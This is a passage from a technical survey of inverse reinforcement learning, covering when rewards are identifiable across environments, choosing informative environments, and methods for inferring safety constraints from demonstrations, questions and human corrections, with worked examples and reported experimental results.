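Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test of a matrix's rank, which is its number of linearly independent columns. For each action a, the robot writes the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant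 if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1. The same test shows that watching two people with different known discount factors in one environment can also be enough.

If the robot has only estimated the dynamics, a small error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, σ, to satisfy

σ > ε · √(2A) · max(γ₁, γ₂)

where ε limits the error in each estimated transition matrix. In the two-tile example, σ is 0.48 if people land at random on the second floor. The guarantee then holds as long as the robot's estimates of where people land are accurate to within about 24 percentage points. If people on the second floor miss their intended tile only 5% of the time, σ falls to 0.045 and the estimates must be accurate to within about 2 points. The reward is still identifiable, but the two explanations now predict that the person heads for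 the dry tile 97.3% and 98.2% of the time. The robot would need about 1,700 choices to become 95% sure which is right.

Sometimes a robot can't identify people's reward, however many environments it observes them in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens when people cannot influence some part of the state, such as the weather, because a reward for sunny days never changes what they do. This does no harm if the robot can't influence the weather either, so they also derive a weaker condition, under which every reward that fits the observed environments leads to an optimal policy in a new one. In their simulated 400-state grid with wind, four environments with different wind patterns were enough for the robot to act optimally under new patterns, although it could never identify the reward.

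Restricting the form of the reward also helps to identify it. In a model of a firm's investments, where the firm cannot influence its productivity shocks, the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the robot could recover it exactly.

### Choosing the most informative environment

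These results show when a set of environments reveals the reward, but not which environment a robot should use next. In Villin and colleagues' method, the robot picks an environment from a fixed list in each round and watches one or more demonstrations there. The aim is to keep regret low in the environment on the list where the robot does worst. Researchers could create such a list by varying the weight or friction of objects in a laboratory, or the road conditions in a driving simulator. Either would cost little compared with paying a skilled person to give demonstrations.

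The method assumes that the reward is linear, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), with known features φ. The person must be Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Villin and colleagues measure the information that an environment P provides by the curvature of the optimal value:

ℋ_P(θ) = ∇²_θ V*_P(θ)

V*_P(θ) is the most that someone with reward parameters θ can achieve in P, including a small bonus for randomness that makes Boltzmann choice optimal. Its slope gives the features that the person's trajectories collect on average, so its curvature shows how quickly their behaviour changes with θ. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the person acts the same way wherever θ lies along it, so demonstrations in P reveal nothing about θ's position in that direction. For a single choice between two options, the curvature is β·p(1 − p)·x·xᵀ, which is 1/β times the information formula for annotators' comparisons.

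In the two-tile example, let *a* be the loss for a step on the wet tile and *b* the loss for heading there. The person's choices on the reliable floor depend only on b + a/2, and their choices on the random floor depend only on b. After many demonstrations on the reliable floor, the robot knows b + a/2 accurately but cannot separate a from b. Its plausible values form a long, thin ellipse, and demonstrations on the random floor would shorten it. With more parameters, the ellipse becomes a *confidence ellipsoid*:

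(θₖ − θ)ᵀ · ℋₖ · (θₖ − θ) ≤ ρ²

Here θₖ is the estimate after k rounds, ℋₖ is the sum of the information from all of them, and ρ² grows only logarithmically with k. The robot then calculates the *information gain* of each environment, a different quantity from the one in bits used earlier:

gₖ(P) = ‖ ℋₖ^(−1/2) · ℋ_P · ℋₖ^(−1/2) ‖

The gain gₖ(P) is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information environment P would add to the information the robot already has. Villin and colleagues prove that regret in P is at most gₖ(P)·ρ², so the environment with the highest gain has the weakest guarantee, and the robot chooses it next.

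Suppose the robot has watched ten demonstrations on the reliable floor and one on the random floor, and each demonstration on a given floor provides the same information. The gain is then 0.1 for the reliable floor and 1 for the random one. If the list also included 50 copies of the reliable floor, each copy would have a gain of 0.1, so the robot would ignore them. A robot that visited every floor in turn would spend 51 of every 52 demonstrations learning about b + a/2.

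### The warm-up and the guarantee

The curvature depends on θ, which the robot does not know at first. The robot therefore starts by cycling through the environments until it has enough information in every direction they can reveal. After this warm-up phase, the curvature at its estimate of θ is close enough to the curvature at the true θ to guide its choices.

If the warm-up takes no more than half of n rounds and the robot watches m demonstrations per round, with m below a certain limit, its regret in every environment on the list is at most of the order of

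d* · d_U / (n·m)

apart from logarithmic factors. d_U is the number of independent reward parameters that the environments can reveal, and d* is a similar number adjusted for noise. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. Regret falls as 1/n because the error in θ falls as 1/√n, and regret is roughly proportional to the square of that error. Halving the regret therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas Lindner and colleagues' worst case takes four times as many samples. Their robot has the harder task, since it also has to learn the dynamics.

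In an environment outside the list, regret can include an extra amount that never shrinks. It comes from parts of the reward that matter there but that the robot cannot learn from any environment on the list. For example, a robot that could watch the person only on the reliable floor could not predict what the person would do on the random one.

The guarantee does not cover Villin and colleagues' own experiments. They used trajectories of 100 steps, β = 20 and 100 rounds with one demonstration each. With these settings, their formula requires a warm-up of more than 800,000 rounds even in the most favourable case. They acknowledge that the requirement is conservative, and they used a third of the rounds as a warm-up instead.

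### Five times fewer demonstrations

The 2026 experiments compared this method with visiting each environment in turn, staying in one environment, and *environment design*, which Buening and colleagues published in 2024. According to Villin and colleagues, environment design picks the dynamics under which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. It had already produced rewards that transferred better than those learned in randomly chosen environments, and had done so from fewer demonstrations, but it had no guarantee.

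One test used lists of ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 environments that the robot had not seen.

| Method | Environments all differ about equally | Some differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the first round | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
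| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

When the environments all differed about equally, most of the benefit came from using several of them. Choosing carefully among them mattered only when some were much more informative than others. Every method did about equally well when all the environments revealed the same information.

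The saving was largest in a test with 100 small mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. A robot that used information gain from the first round had the same regret after 20 demonstrations as one that visited the mazes in turn had after 100. The version that the theory covers, which starts with a warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The robot often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the person wanders at random, which shows that they value all the reachable tiles equally.

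Choosing by information gain also takes less computation than environment design. Villin and colleagues say that the number of planning problems environment design must solve to pick an environment grows with the number of rounds so far times the number of environments. With 100 mazes, that product is 10,000 by the hundredth round. Their own method reuses policies it has already computed.

A designer who cannot adapt the plan between demonstrations could choose every environment in advance. This worked fairly well on the randomly generated environments, but in the mazes it did worse than visiting them in turn. All these demonstrations came from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, with the β the robot assumed.

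### When the assumed β is wrong

Villin and colleagues prove in an appendix what happens when the assumed β is slightly wrong. Because of the ambiguity of scale, the robot infers β*/β times the true reward, where β* is the person's true value. The limit on its regret then rises by an amount proportional to

(β*/β − 1)²

and further demonstrations do not remove this extra regret. The additional amount is 25 times larger for an error of 50% than for an error of 10%.

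However, the proof covers only small errors in the assumed β, and how small depends on the task. With the experiments' settings and the largest reward parameters the method allows, the assumed β could be off by only about one part in 200,000. A robot might know a real person's β only to within a factor of two, so the result gives little reassurance about real people. The extra regret may be avoidable, since it arises because the robot in this analysis also chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the scale of the reward.

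A larger problem is that the proof requires a single rescaled reward to explain the person's behaviour in every environment. Someone who becomes clumsier on a moving floor has a different β there, so no single scale fits. False beliefs cause a similar failure. If the person minds being on the wet tile but has not noticed that the second floor moves them at random, they will head for the dry tile 98% of the time on both floors. The robot will conclude that they mind heading for the wet tile rather than being on it.

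## Inferring safety constraints from safe behaviour

A *constrained Markov decision process* generalises the earlier limit on wet steps. The person maximises their expected reward while keeping the expected discounted total of a non-negative cost c(s,a) within a limit b. If b is zero, the person can never do anything that has a cost, and the constraint is *hard*. If b is above zero, the constraint is *soft*. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint lets some trajectories exceed the limit as long as the average does not. For example, if crossing the wet tile costs 1 and the limit is an average of 0.5 per trip, the person may cross on at most half of their trips, however large the reward for crossing.

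### Why a penalty may not carry over

A penalty can reproduce the effect of a constraint in one task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that sometimes no single penalty can do this for two tasks, even if the robot knows both rewards. Suppose the shortcut across the wet tile saves two steps, and one person loses 1 point per step while another, who is carrying a heavy box, loses 2. With a limit of 0.5, both do best by crossing on half their trips. A penalty can explain the first person's behaviour only if it is exactly 2 points, which makes the two routes equally good, but the second person's behaviour requires a penalty of exactly 4. Even a robot that serves only the first person, and has the right penalty, could exceed the limit by crossing on every trip, because it would lose no points by doing so.

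A large enough penalty works for a hard constraint, but to set it the robot would have to know the most anyone could gain by breaking the rule. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to learn constraints separately. If experts are safe but otherwise imperfect, it would be better for a robot to learn only the constraints they follow.

### Finding the route that nobody takes

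Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot knows the reward and the dynamics, and look for the hard constraints C that make the demonstrations most likely. Assuming a known reward is fairly mild because, as Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the main task, such as reaching a destination quickly, is often easy to write down, while the exceptions are harder.

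For a noisily rational person, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ | C) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β·R) over every trajectory that C allows. Forbidding something the person never did removes terms from Z(C), which raises the probability of everything they did. The increase is largest when the forbidden behaviour would have been very probable without the constraint.

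Suppose three routes lead to a storeroom: 4 steps through a workshop, 6 along a corridor or 8 across a yard. A person loses 1 point per step, β is 1, and the person takes the corridor on all ten trips.

| What the rule forbids | Workshop | Corridor | Yard | Probability of ten corridor trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 in 2.0 billion |
| Yard | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | 1 in 1.7 billion |
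| Workshop | – | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Workshop and yard | – | 1 | – | 1 |

If only the yard were forbidden, the person would still go through the workshop on 88% of trips and the corridor on 12%, so that constraint explains almost nothing. The robot therefore adds the constraint on the workshop first, then repeats the calculation to see whether another constraint would help.

The robot needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints, because the most likely explanation is always that everything the person didn't do is off limits. Scobee and Sastry's robot stops when a new constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the observed trips and its predictions by less than a threshold. In this example, the divergence falls from 2.14 to 0.13 when the robot rules out the workshop, and to 0 when it also rules out the yard. With a threshold of 0.1, which they used for their main results, the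 robot would forbid both. But the person may have avoided the yard only because it was further. Someone allowed to cross the yard would have a 28% chance of never doing so in ten trips, but only a 2% chance in thirty.

In a 2019 simulation on a 9 × 9 grid, Scobee and Sastry's method used 100 demonstrations to find several of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They learned a reward from walks through the empty space, then inferred the constraints from walks with the obstacle in place. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it.

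### Keeping several constraints in mind

This method gives the robot a single set of constraints, without a measure of how likely that set is to be correct. A Bayesian robot instead assigns a probability to each set it considers and updates these probabilities after each trip.

Suppose the robot initially gives the workshop and the yard each an independent 10% chance of being off limits. After the ten corridor trips, it is practically certain that the workshop is off limits but only 28% sure that the yard is. If it had started from even odds, it would be 78% sure about the yard. The prior matters much more for the yard because the person had little reason to go there. A robot with this belief could avoid the yard on ordinary errands while remaining uncertain whether it is off limits.

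Liu and colleagues list Bayesian methods from 2019 and 2023 for environments with a finite number of states, and a 2023 method for continuous environments that uses variational inference, an approximation. Bayesian methods can still require a known reward. According to Lindner and colleagues, the one by Papadimitriou and colleagues assumes that the robot knows it.

### Constraints for robots that move continuously

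A robot with continuously moving joints has too many possible states and actions to test one at a time. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network, ζ(s,a), whose output should be close to 1 for permitted actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated robot learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraints. The network then changes in the direction

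E_demonstrator[∇ log ζ] − E_robot[∇ log ζ]

This raises ζ for what the demonstrator did and lowers it for what the robot did. In the storeroom example, the robot would first use the workshop, where the person never goes, so ζ would fall there and the robot would switch to the corridor. Another term pushes ζ towards 1 to discourage unnecessary constraints.

In one of the 2020 tests, a robot was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile. Without constraints, it moved back and forth on one tile to collect more points. With the learned constraints, it went around the track like the demonstrator. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned not to enter an area behind its starting point. Anwar and colleagues then applied its constraints to a robot with two disabled legs and to a simple robot with a different reward. Both matched expert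 performance. Constraints from two comparison methods also kept these robots out of the forbidden area, but ruled out so much else that the robots earned less than those that ignored the constraints. For the simple robot, Anwar and colleagues had retrained the network to consider only position, so they had already chosen which features could matter.

The network scores a whole trajectory by multiplying ζ over its steps, so a long trajectory can score low even when ζ is close to 1 at every step. Fifty steps with ζ = 0.98 give a product of only 0.36. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) argues that this can make a robot too cautious, while large rewards can still lead it through places where ζ is about 0.5. The paper's method, SafeQIL, assesses each step separately. The robot receives the task's reward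 in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere. Training also discourages it from valuing an unfamiliar action more highly than the nearest demonstrated one. The robot can therefore learn to return to familiar states after leaving them. However, SafeQIL requires observed rewards and produces a policy for one task, not constraints that the robot could use in another.

### Mixing safe policies

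The demonstrators' rewards are often unknown. Drivers who share a road may have different destinations and tastes, but they mostly follow the same rules. Lindner and colleagues use these shared rules in CoCoRL, a method that needs only safe demonstrations.

The method summarises each policy π by its *feature expectations* f(π), the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. It assumes that the cost of a policy is a weighted sum of these totals, so constraint j has the form φⱼ·f(π) ≤ bⱼ, with unknown weights φⱼ and an unknown limit bⱼ. If two policies obey the constraint, a robot that follows the first with probability λ and the second otherwise also obeys it:

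φⱼ·[ λ·f(π₁) + (1−λ)·f(π₂) ] ≤ λ·bⱼ + (1−λ)·bⱼ = bⱼ

For example, suppose three couriers are known to be safe. On an average trip, the first spends 2 minutes near pedestrians and 8 on a steep path, the second spends 6 and 2, and the third spends 2 and 2. Plotted on a graph, these pairs of times form the corners of a triangle, their *convex hull*, and every policy inside it is safe. A policy with 4 minutes near pedestrians and 5 on the steep path lies on its edge. A policy with 6 and 8 lies outside, although one courier spends 6 minutes near pedestrians and another spends 8 on the steep path. The safety rule might be that the two times add up to no more than 10 minutes, which all three couriers obey and this policy breaks.

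Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. A robot that stays within the hull may be unable to improve on the people it watched. If its new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the hull is always a corner, and each corner is one of the demonstrations. The robot can do better only if the reward depends on something other than those features.

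The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. If the only feature is total distance driven, regardless of speed, no weight on it can express a speed limit. Estimating the features also takes data. With five features, three constraints, 100 demonstrators and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires about 22,000 recorded trajectories from each demonstrator to be 95% sure that no limit is exceeded by more than 0.1.

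With enough varied demonstrations, the robot's regret falls to zero if the demonstrators are optimal or Boltzmann-rational and their rewards come from the same distribution as the robot's. For Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, however, the bound on how many demonstrations are enough can be too large to help in estimating how many a robot would need in practice. With β = 1, five features and γ = 0.9, it is more than 10²² for 95% confidence.

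### Safe driving with an unfamiliar goal

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning that represent the constraints as part of the reward. On 10 × 10 grids with limits on visits to certain squares, CoCoRL always produced safe policies, and their reward approached the best a safe policy could achieve as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three alternatives learned safe policies, even though one was given each demonstrator's true reward.

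They also tested an ideal imitator, which stored the demonstrators' exact policies and chose the best one for each new reward. It matched CoCoRL on the grids when the dynamics stayed the same. When the demonstrations came from a grid where 20% of moves were random and the test grid had no random moves, the stored policies broke the limits but CoCoRL's did not.

In a driving simulator, the robot learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to go straight on. CoCoRL remained safe and earned much more reward than the imitator. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these constraints conflicted with the reward. It broke the constraints far more often when the goal changed, probably because the penalty it had learned was the wrong size for the new goal.

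CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards in the simulator. With fewer, its planner sometimes found no policy inside the safe set, and the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The demonstrations in all these tests came from simulated drivers and agents whose behaviour was safe by design.

### Shared rules and different tastes

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (MOCI) takes a different approach to people with different goals and estimates their rewards along with the constraints. It doesn't need to know who gave which demonstration, but the designer must choose the number of types of people. The robot repeats three steps:

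1. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type of person.
2. It adjusts each type's reward to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. It looks for an unvisited state that would make all the trajectories more likely if it were off limits, and adds the best candidate to the shared constraints.

Different goals can help here because they give people reasons to visit different places. In the storeroom example, someone who went to the yard to collect a parcel would show that the yard is not off limits.

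The 2026 tests used small grids with ten trajectories from a person who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Both had to avoid water. On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of maximum-likelihood inference and 0.36 for the neural method. Separating the two types of people helped little. Over 50 runs, the full method had an error of 0.0233, compared with 0.0267 for a version that assumed a single type. Both people also disliked water, so the test does not show whether MOCI can distinguish a rule from a dislike that everyone shares. MOCI also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither person had entered them.

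### Why someone never goes there

Those ordinary squares illustrate a general problem. A person may avoid a place for several reasons, and the robot should respond to them differently:

- A rule forbids it, so the robot should stay out as well.
- The place is of no use to the person, but the robot may need it for another task.
- The person doesn't know about it, so the robot could use it and perhaps tell them.
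- The person is physically unable to go there, but the robot may be able to.

If the person in the storeroom example did not know about the workshop, they would choose between the corridor and the yard exactly as if a rule forbade the workshop, so we could not tell the two explanations apart however many trips we observed. Scobee and Sastry count both a legal speed limit and a car engine's limit on acceleration as constraints. This is reasonable for predicting that car, but a robot with a more powerful engine should keep only the speed limit.

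The methods make opposite errors about places the person had no reason to use. Maximum-likelihood inference identifies constraints from useful places that the person avoided, so it can miss a rule that never inconvenienced them. If a rule did forbid the yard, a robot with a high threshold would not learn it, and might break it the first time it was sent there. CoCoRL avoids this error by treating everything outside the hull as potentially unsafe, but this also rules out many harmless policies. A rule may also depend on conditions absent from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather.

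Careless demonstrators are also a problem for Scobee and Sastry's method, because one accidental trip through the workshop stops the robot from ever learning that the workshop is off limits. A less strict model might assume that people forget a rule on 5% of trips and then choose a route as if the rule did not exist. Under this model, 19 trips along the corridor and one through the workshop would favour a rule against the workshop over no rule by a factor of about 10¹⁵. However, the robot would need to estimate how often people forget, and too high an estimate would make it doubt real constraints.

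A lapse does more harm in CoCoRL, because the method assumes every demonstration is safe. If a fourth courier carelessly spent 6 minutes near pedestrians and 8 on the steep path, that point would become a corner of the safe set, and the robot could repeat the mistake on every trip. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations among the method's main limitations.

### A partner's physical limits

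Sometimes the constraint a robot needs to learn is a physical limit of its partner. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that watches two others carry an object together and then takes the place of one of them. The remaining partner has a hidden limit, such as a joint that cannot turn beyond a certain angle. If the partner never turns that joint far, it may be unable to, or the task may not require it.

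The other robot's behaviour helps distinguish these explanations, because it has to compensate for what its partner can't do. For each possible limit, Ye and colleagues predict how both robots would act if each responded in a noisily rational way to the other, and compare the predictions with what the robots did. The observer then plans a new task using only movements that the partner can probably make.

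The table shows results after eight demonstrations. Error is the difference between the inferred and true limits on a scale from 0 to 1, and success is the share of new tasks with obstacles that the robots completed.

| Task | Error, watching both robots | Error, watching only the partner | Success, ignoring limits | Success, inferred limits | Success, known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 0.002 | 0.000 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
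| Two fixed robot arms | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0% | 85% | 89% |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 0.009 | 0.042 | 26% | 63% | 70% |

Watching both robots also helped with the rod when there were only one or two demonstrations. But the robots were simulated, the observer knew their goals and how they chose their actions, and its list of possible limits included the true one. Ye and colleagues leave partnerships with people to future work.

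People's limits are harder to infer because they vary and can change as someone gets tired. In *Online Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy*, Zhu, Nguyen Le and colleagues (2024) propose learning these limits from the forces a person applies while carrying something with a robot. Their simplest rule treats a force above a threshold as a sign that the person can manage the movement, and a weaker force as a sign that they may be unable to. But a comfortable person who lets the robot do the work would also apply little force, so the robot could mistake their trust for a physical limit. The researchers recorded two people on five runs each and found different patterns of force, but did not test the learning method.

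## Asking about constraints without breaking them

After watching ten trips along the corridor, the robot in the storeroom example may still not know whether the yard is off limits. It could find out by driving across the yard and seeing whether anyone objects. If it starts from even odds and people always object to a broken rule, this test provides 1 bit of information, the most any yes-or-no test can provide. But the test also has a 50% chance of breaking the rule. If crossing the yard only incurred a penalty, the robot could weigh the points it might lose against what it would learn, but no gain justifies breaking a constraint.

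The robot could get the same bit without the risk by asking the person about the yard, or 0.53 bits if the person answers correctly nine times out of ten. It then has to decide what to ask about, since a house contains thousands of things it might disturb.

### Asking which changes are acceptable

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that knows the reward and the dynamics. It changes a feature of its surroundings, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, only after the person has said it may.

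Most features never matter. The robot looks for policies that would be best under some combination of permissions, and considers asking only about features that at least one of these policies changes. It first plans as though it had every permission and notes what this plan changes. It then plans again without some of those permissions, and continues until no new features appear. For example, a robot that has to fetch a parcel might find four plans:

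| Plan | What it changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Open the door and move a box | Door, box | 9 |
| Open the door and squeeze past the box | Door | 7 |
| Go around the outside | Nothing | 2 |

None of these plans touches the vase on the shelf, so the robot never asks about it. If it can ask two questions, it chooses the pair with the lowest worst-case regret. Asking about the carpet and the door leaves it at most 2 points short, which happens if the person protects the carpet but would have let it move the box. Asking about the carpet and the box can leave it 7 points short, and asking about the door and the box can leave it 8 points short.

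The same researchers' 2020 paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes*, considers a robot that starts without a plan it knows is safe. It asks one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose the way around the outside is closed, so the robot must either open the door or cross the carpet. It thinks the person will allow the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. Asking about the door first takes 1.3 questions on average, and asking about the carpet first takes 1.8. In larger problems, finding the best order takes too long. In simulation, the paper's algorithm chose nearly optimal questions with much less computation than a method that guarantees the best ones.

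Both methods assume that people answer truthfully. The robot also can't ask about a side effect that its model leaves out, such as a noise that wakes a baby.

### Showing behaviour that never happened

A robot that does not know the dynamics cannot list its plans and their side effects like this. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, start with a robot that knows neither the dynamics, nor the reward, nor which states are unsafe. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

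1. The robot acts at random and uses the results to train a model that predicts what happens next.
2. It uses the model to invent trajectories, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels.
3. The robot plans with the model and the predicted labels.

To invent a trajectory τ, the robot maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability that the model gives to τ, and J(τ) measures how useful the person's labels would be. A higher λ makes the trajectories more realistic. Ideally J would be the value of information, but this takes too much computation, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and create one trajectory with each:

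- The networks disagree most about the labels.
- The predicted reward is as high as possible, which reveals bad behaviour that the robot would mistake for good.
- The predicted reward is as low as possible, which adds unsafe states to the data.
- The trajectory is as different as possible from those the person has already labelled.

In the main safety test, the robot had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It trained from a starting point near the goal but was tested from one near the trap. With two other methods, the robot asked only about states it visited in training. It rarely came near the trap, did not learn to recognise any unsafe state, and crashed 75% of the time in the test. With ReQueST, it learned to recognise every unsafe state and never crashed.

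This test suited ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues designed it so that the robot should do best with λ = 0, which let it ask about any position on the map, whether or not it could get there. In a car-racing game, however, the robot did best when it asked only about trajectories that were possible according to its model. All the users were simulated and labelled states according to the true reward.

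The robot may also enter unsafe states while exploring randomly in the first step. Reddy and colleagues point out that the robot can reuse the resulting model for many tasks, so it does not have to repeat the damage. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

The robot learns a penalty for unsafe steps rather than a constraint against them. Each label has a fixed reward, and the robot averages these rewards over the labels it considers possible for a step. If a good step is worth 1 point and an unsafe one −10, the robot will accept one unsafe step in return for eleven extra good ones. A step with a 5% chance of being unsafe and a 95% chance of being neutral loses half a point on average.

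### Corrections that rule out constraints

Someone who is watching a robot may be able to step in just before it breaks a rule. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use these corrections to learn the constraint. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. It knows the dynamics and the cost J of the task, but not the weights w in the constraint

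g(ξ; w) = φ₀(ξ) + w₁·φ₁(ξ) + … + wᵣ·φᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

Here ξ is the robot's plan and each φ is a known feature, such as how far a cup tilts. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

B(ξ; w) = J(ξ) − η·ln(−g(ξ; w))

The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the edge of the safe region, and η determines how cautious the robot is.

The robot uses only the direction of a correction, such as "left", and ignores its strength. Xie and colleagues assume that corrections point, on average, in a direction that lowers B under the true weights, and that people give them while the plan is still safe. The robot discards any weights w that would make either assumption false. Both conditions are linear in w, so each keeps only the weights on one side of a flat boundary.

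With two unknown weights, the possible values might start as a square, and each correction cuts a piece off. The cut passes through the weights the robot is currently using, because no correction could improve its plan under those weights. If they are near a corner, the cut may remove very little, so the robot uses the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the remaining area. With r weights, each correction then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. That guarantees removing half the area with two weights but only 5% of the volume with 20, where halving the possibilities could take 14 corrections.

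This gives an upper bound on the number of corrections:

K = ln(V_target / V_start) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

V_start is the volume of the starting region, and V_target is the volume of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person. K is 16 for a simulated pendulum task with two weights, where the starting region is a square with sides of 8 and the target is a circle with a radius of 0.02. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, which is the result if one leaves π out of the circle's area. The robot needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that used both the direction and the strength of each correction. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives 69, but 25 to 30 corrections were enough.

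The robot can also detect when none of the weights in its starting region fit, because the cuts then push the remaining possibilities against the region's edge. If the robot's weights are very close to the edge after K − 1 corrections, it reports that its model is probably wrong. In a test where the true weights were outside the starting square, it stopped after seven corrections. A constraint that depends on a feature the robot lacks would be a harder test.

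Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games and on a real robot arm. The table shows the average results.

| Task | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Moving an arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water into a sink with a real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

The method failed mainly because people made mistakes. One wrong correction can remove the true weights, and the robot never restores weights it has removed. Xie and colleagues suggest making each cut less strict or filtering out likely mistakes, but leave both to future work.

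The method also does not guarantee safety while the robot is learning. In one example, the simulated arm still hit the slot after four corrections. In the water task, the researchers sealed the pot's nozzle until the person was satisfied with the robot's movement.

### Choosing where a demonstration starts

The drone learned only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were above the gate and people had little reason to correct it near the bottom edge. It would have failed if the target had been lower. A robot that chose its own tasks could avoid such gaps in what it learns.

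*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the robot choose where each demonstration starts and ends. The robot knows the dynamics and assumes the demonstrator takes a short path that no small change would improve. If the path bends where nothing known prevents a straighter one, it must be touching an unknown obstacle. Each point of contact shows where the obstacle's edge is and which way it faces.

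The robot fits a *Gaussian process* to these points, which is a statistical model that predicts the value of the constraint everywhere and how uncertain each prediction is. The robot then draws several plausible obstacles from the model and finds the point on each one's edge where the model is most uncertain. It looks for a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that a short path between them would probably touch the obstacle there. Because the robot doesn't know the obstacle's shape in advance, it searches both along the edge, in case the obstacle bulges outwards, and at right angles to the edge, in case it curves inwards.

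Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured how often the robot correctly predicted whether a point was safe, using 2,500 random points for the wheeled vehicle and 27,000 for the quadcopter.

| Simulated task | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled vehicle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
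| Wheeled vehicle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Most of the space was easy to classify, so the gap between chosen and random starts and goals is clearer in the number of errors. For the third obstacle, the robot misclassified 11 points with chosen ones and 127 with random ones. Choosing them also worked better on a real arm with seven joints, but Qiu and colleagues give no overall accuracy for that test.

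An optimiser produced the simulated demonstrations, so these results do not show how the method handles human error. A careful person who keeps 10 centimetres away from an obstacle would make the obstacle look 10 centimetres larger. The robot might also request an unsafe starting point. In the experiments, it required most starts and goals to have at least a 55% chance of being safe, but the threshold was 30% for one kind of start. A person who knows the constraint could refuse an unsafe request.

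### What the four methods take for granted

| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Person | Remaining danger while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about features (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) | Known | Known | Answers truthfully | Side effects missing from the model |
| Imagined behaviour (Reddy and colleagues) | Learned from labels | Learned first | Labels states correctly | Random exploration |
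| Corrections (Xie and colleagues) | Known | Known | Usually corrects in the right direction, and in time | A late or mistaken correction |
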